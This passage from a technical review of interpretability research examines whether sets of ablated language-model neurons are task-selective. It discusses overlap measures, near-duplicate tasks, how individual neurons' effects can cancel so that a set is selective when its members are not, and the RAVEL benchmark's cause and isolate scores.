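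Wang and colleagues seem to contradict these results. They grouped their top neurons by which tasks shared them, then masked one group at a time. Masking neurons shared by two or more tasks usually did more damage than masking neurons specific to one, especially if one of the shared tasks was answering questions about images. However, for each target task they plotted only the most damaging group shared by two tasks and the most damaging group shared by three, next to a single task-specific group. The largest of several effects will tend to exceed a single one even if sharing makes no difference.

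Both findings can be true, because a set can become selective by losing its most important neurons. Suppose the shared neurons in a set have effects of (20, 20, 20, 20) on four tasks, the first of which is the source task, and the other neurons have effects of (10, 0, 0, 0). If the effects add up, ablating the whole set gives (30, 20, 20, 20), which has an impact score of 90 and a preference value of 0.01. Sparing the shared neurons raises the preference value to 1, but it lowers the impact score to 10 and reduces the damage to the source task by two thirds. Researchers who spare shared neurons should therefore report both the impact score and the preference value, with and without the shared neurons ablated.

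### Sharing neurons and sharing effects

Counting how many neurons two sets have in common is much cheaper than ablating them. The usual measure is the Jaccard index:

overlap = number of neurons in both sets / number of neurons in at least one set

Han and colleagues found an average overlap of 12.9% between two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. For sets of equal size, an overlap of 12.9% means that each set shares 23% of its neurons with the other, and 3.0% means that it shares 6%. The overlap was 4.3 times as large within domains as between them, compared with a ratio of 10.3 for the effects, so counting neurons understated how separate the domains were.

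Overlap can also mislead about which sets are selective. In the legal study, the proportion of shared neurons was more than twice as large in Gemma-3-12B as in Qwen3-8B, yet Gemma's sets were far more selective. Overlap counts every neuron equally, but a few neurons may cause most of the damage when a set is ablated. It also misses indirect effects. If one task's neurons supply information to another's, ablating them harms both tasks, even if the two tasks share no top neurons.

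*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used two scoring methods to find sets of neurons for six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For the same task, the two methods' sets had an average overlap of only 0.16, but their specificity gaps were close, at 29.4 and 26.8 points. Largely different sets of neurons can therefore have similar effects, so the set found for a task may be one of many.

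The top-scoring neurons also vary between examples of the same task. The researchers chose the top 10% of neurons for each of 1,000 examples of a task and kept those that appeared in at least half of the lists. With the first scoring method, the neurons they kept made up only about 4% of a typical example's list. The task mentioned earlier, which was not harmed by ablating its own set, was naming the person who receives something. When they repeated the test in one model using learned features instead of neurons, ablating the shared features again did no harm, but ablating each example's own features made the right name far less probable. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples.

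Sets of whole attention heads and neuron blocks overlap heavily across tasks, and their effects are not very task-specific either. The average specificity gap with the first scoring method was only 0.7 points. The size of these units explains much of this result. Gemma 2 2B has only 234 of them, including 26 blocks with 9,216 neurons each. The top 10% for almost any task contains most of those blocks, so the sets for different tasks are almost bound to be similar. By contrast, the sets of individual neurons in the same model averaged 2,242 neurons, or 0.9% of the total.

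The neuron sets were selective but had substantial side effects. In Gemma 2 2B, arithmetic and the multiple-choice tasks typically lost 26 to 31% of their accuracy when another task's set was ablated. In the 46-task study, side effects in other domains averaged 2.5 points. The difference is partly because the Gemma study's sets were about nine times larger as a proportion of the model. That study also used much smaller models and set neurons to zero instead of using twin values. The published results don't show how much each factor contributed. Zeroing alone doesn't explain the side effects, because replacing the zeros with means raised the average gap only from 29.4 to 36.1 points.

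### Which tasks count as different

Near-duplicate tasks lower the preference value, just as the duplicate tokens discussed earlier do. Two of the six tasks in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* are the easy and hard halves of one collection of science questions. Suppose a set of neurons lowers the score on the easy half by 60 points, on the hard half by 50 and on the other four tasks by 0. Its preference value is 0.62 across the six tasks, but merging the two halves raises it to 1.

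Han and colleagues avoid this by grouping tasks into domains, but their within-domain average gives the most weight to formal tasks. They average over pairs of tasks, and 380 of the 580 pairs within a domain are pairs of formal tasks, which also have the largest effects. Weighting each domain equally reduces the average drop within a domain from 25.9 to 19.1 points, and the ratio from 10.3 to about 8. Some of the formal tasks are also very similar, such as sums written in digits and sums written in words, so part of the large effect may reflect shared arithmetic rather than a general ability to reason formally.

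Tasks can also resemble one another in wording or layout. Seven of the nine physical tasks and three of the social tasks show the model two solved examples before the question, which could explain some of the side effects between those domains. The researchers checked whether similar wording accounted for the overlap within domains. Belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap after they controlled for prompt similarity, but the relationship was much weaker when they measured similarity with a method designed to compare the meanings of whole sentences (a coefficient of 0.14) than with three simpler measures (0.38 to 0.47).

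Zeroing the "legal neurons" for one country's law tended to lower accuracy on the other two countries' law as well, even though the questions were in different languages. But in several models, the legal sets also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and everyday physics. All five of these tasks are multiple-choice, while mathematics and translation are not, so some of the shared neurons may be involved in choosing between options. Testing legal questions that need a written answer, alongside multiple-choice questions on unrelated subjects, would help to show whether the shared neurons are tied to law or to the multiple-choice format.

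The inputs within a task matter too. Wang and colleagues found that, among the groups of neurons that captioning shared with another task, the most damaging was the one shared with reading text, because their pictures contained writing. When they removed the writing, the most damaging group was the one shared with answering questions about images.

### A selective set of unselective neurons

Even a perfectly selective set may contain no selective neurons. Here are four neurons whose effects add up:

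| Ablated | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Preference value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Second neuron | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Third neuron | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Fourth neuron | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| All four | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each neuron affects all the tasks equally strongly, but its effects on tasks 2 to 4 cancel those of the other neurons. Li and colleagues found that a neuron can help one task and hinder another, so such mixed signs do occur. Conversely, four neurons that each affect a different task are perfectly selective individually, but together they affect all four tasks.

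The first case requires negative effects or interactions. If effects add up and none is negative, the set's shares are an average of its members' shares, weighted by impact. As with pooling over inputs, the set's preference value then can't be higher than the weighted average of its members' values, so a highly selective set must contain selective neurons.

Effects on accuracy don't add up in this way, however. Suppose the right answer leads by 3.5 logits on task 1 and by 4 logits on task 2, and ablating any one of four neurons lowers the first lead by 1 and the second by 0.9. Each neuron affects both tasks almost equally. Ablating all four lowers the leads by 4 and 3.6, so the model gets task 1 wrong but still gets task 2 right. The set therefore affects only task 1 when measured by accuracy. Backup between neurons, discussed earlier, can create similar patterns.

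The sets of "language neurons" are therefore selective as sets, but the published effects don't show that any individual neuron in them affects only language. Researchers could check this by ablating a sample of the neurons one at a time and measuring changes in logits instead of accuracy.

### Changing one attribute and leaving others alone

*RAVEL*, a 2024 benchmark by Huang, Wu and colleagues, tests selectivity on a finer scale, using attributes of the same thing instead of separate tasks. For a city, these include its country, continent and language. The researchers run a model on "Tokyo", copy part of its internal state into a run on "Paris", and ask about several attributes. If they want to change only the continent, the model should place Paris in Asia but still answer that its people speak French.

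The benchmark gives each method two scores. The *cause* score is the proportion of answers about the target attribute that change as intended, and the *isolate* score is the proportion of answers about other attributes that stay the same. The final score is their average. An intervention that does nothing scores 0 for cause and 1 for isolate, while one that completely turns Paris into Tokyo scores 1 for cause and 0 for isolate. Both average 0.5, so only a score above 0.5 indicates an ability to separate the attributes.

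In Llama 2 7B, the best method learned directions in the model's internal vectors, training them to change the target attribute and preserve the others. It outperformed methods that selected individual numbers from the same vectors. Huang and colleagues concluded that researchers need to look beyond single neurons because the model spreads an attribute over many of them.

Their "neurons" were entries in the vector that passes between layers, not the hidden units inside the neuron blocks that the other studies in this section ablated. The result therefore doesn't show that hidden units are worse than learned directions. In Gemma 2 2B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared hidden units with features from sparse autoencoders, which are also learned directions. The average specificity gap was 29.7% of baseline accuracy for the hidden units and 28.3% for the features. The features were therefore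 no more selective, although they described each task with sets about a tenth of the size.
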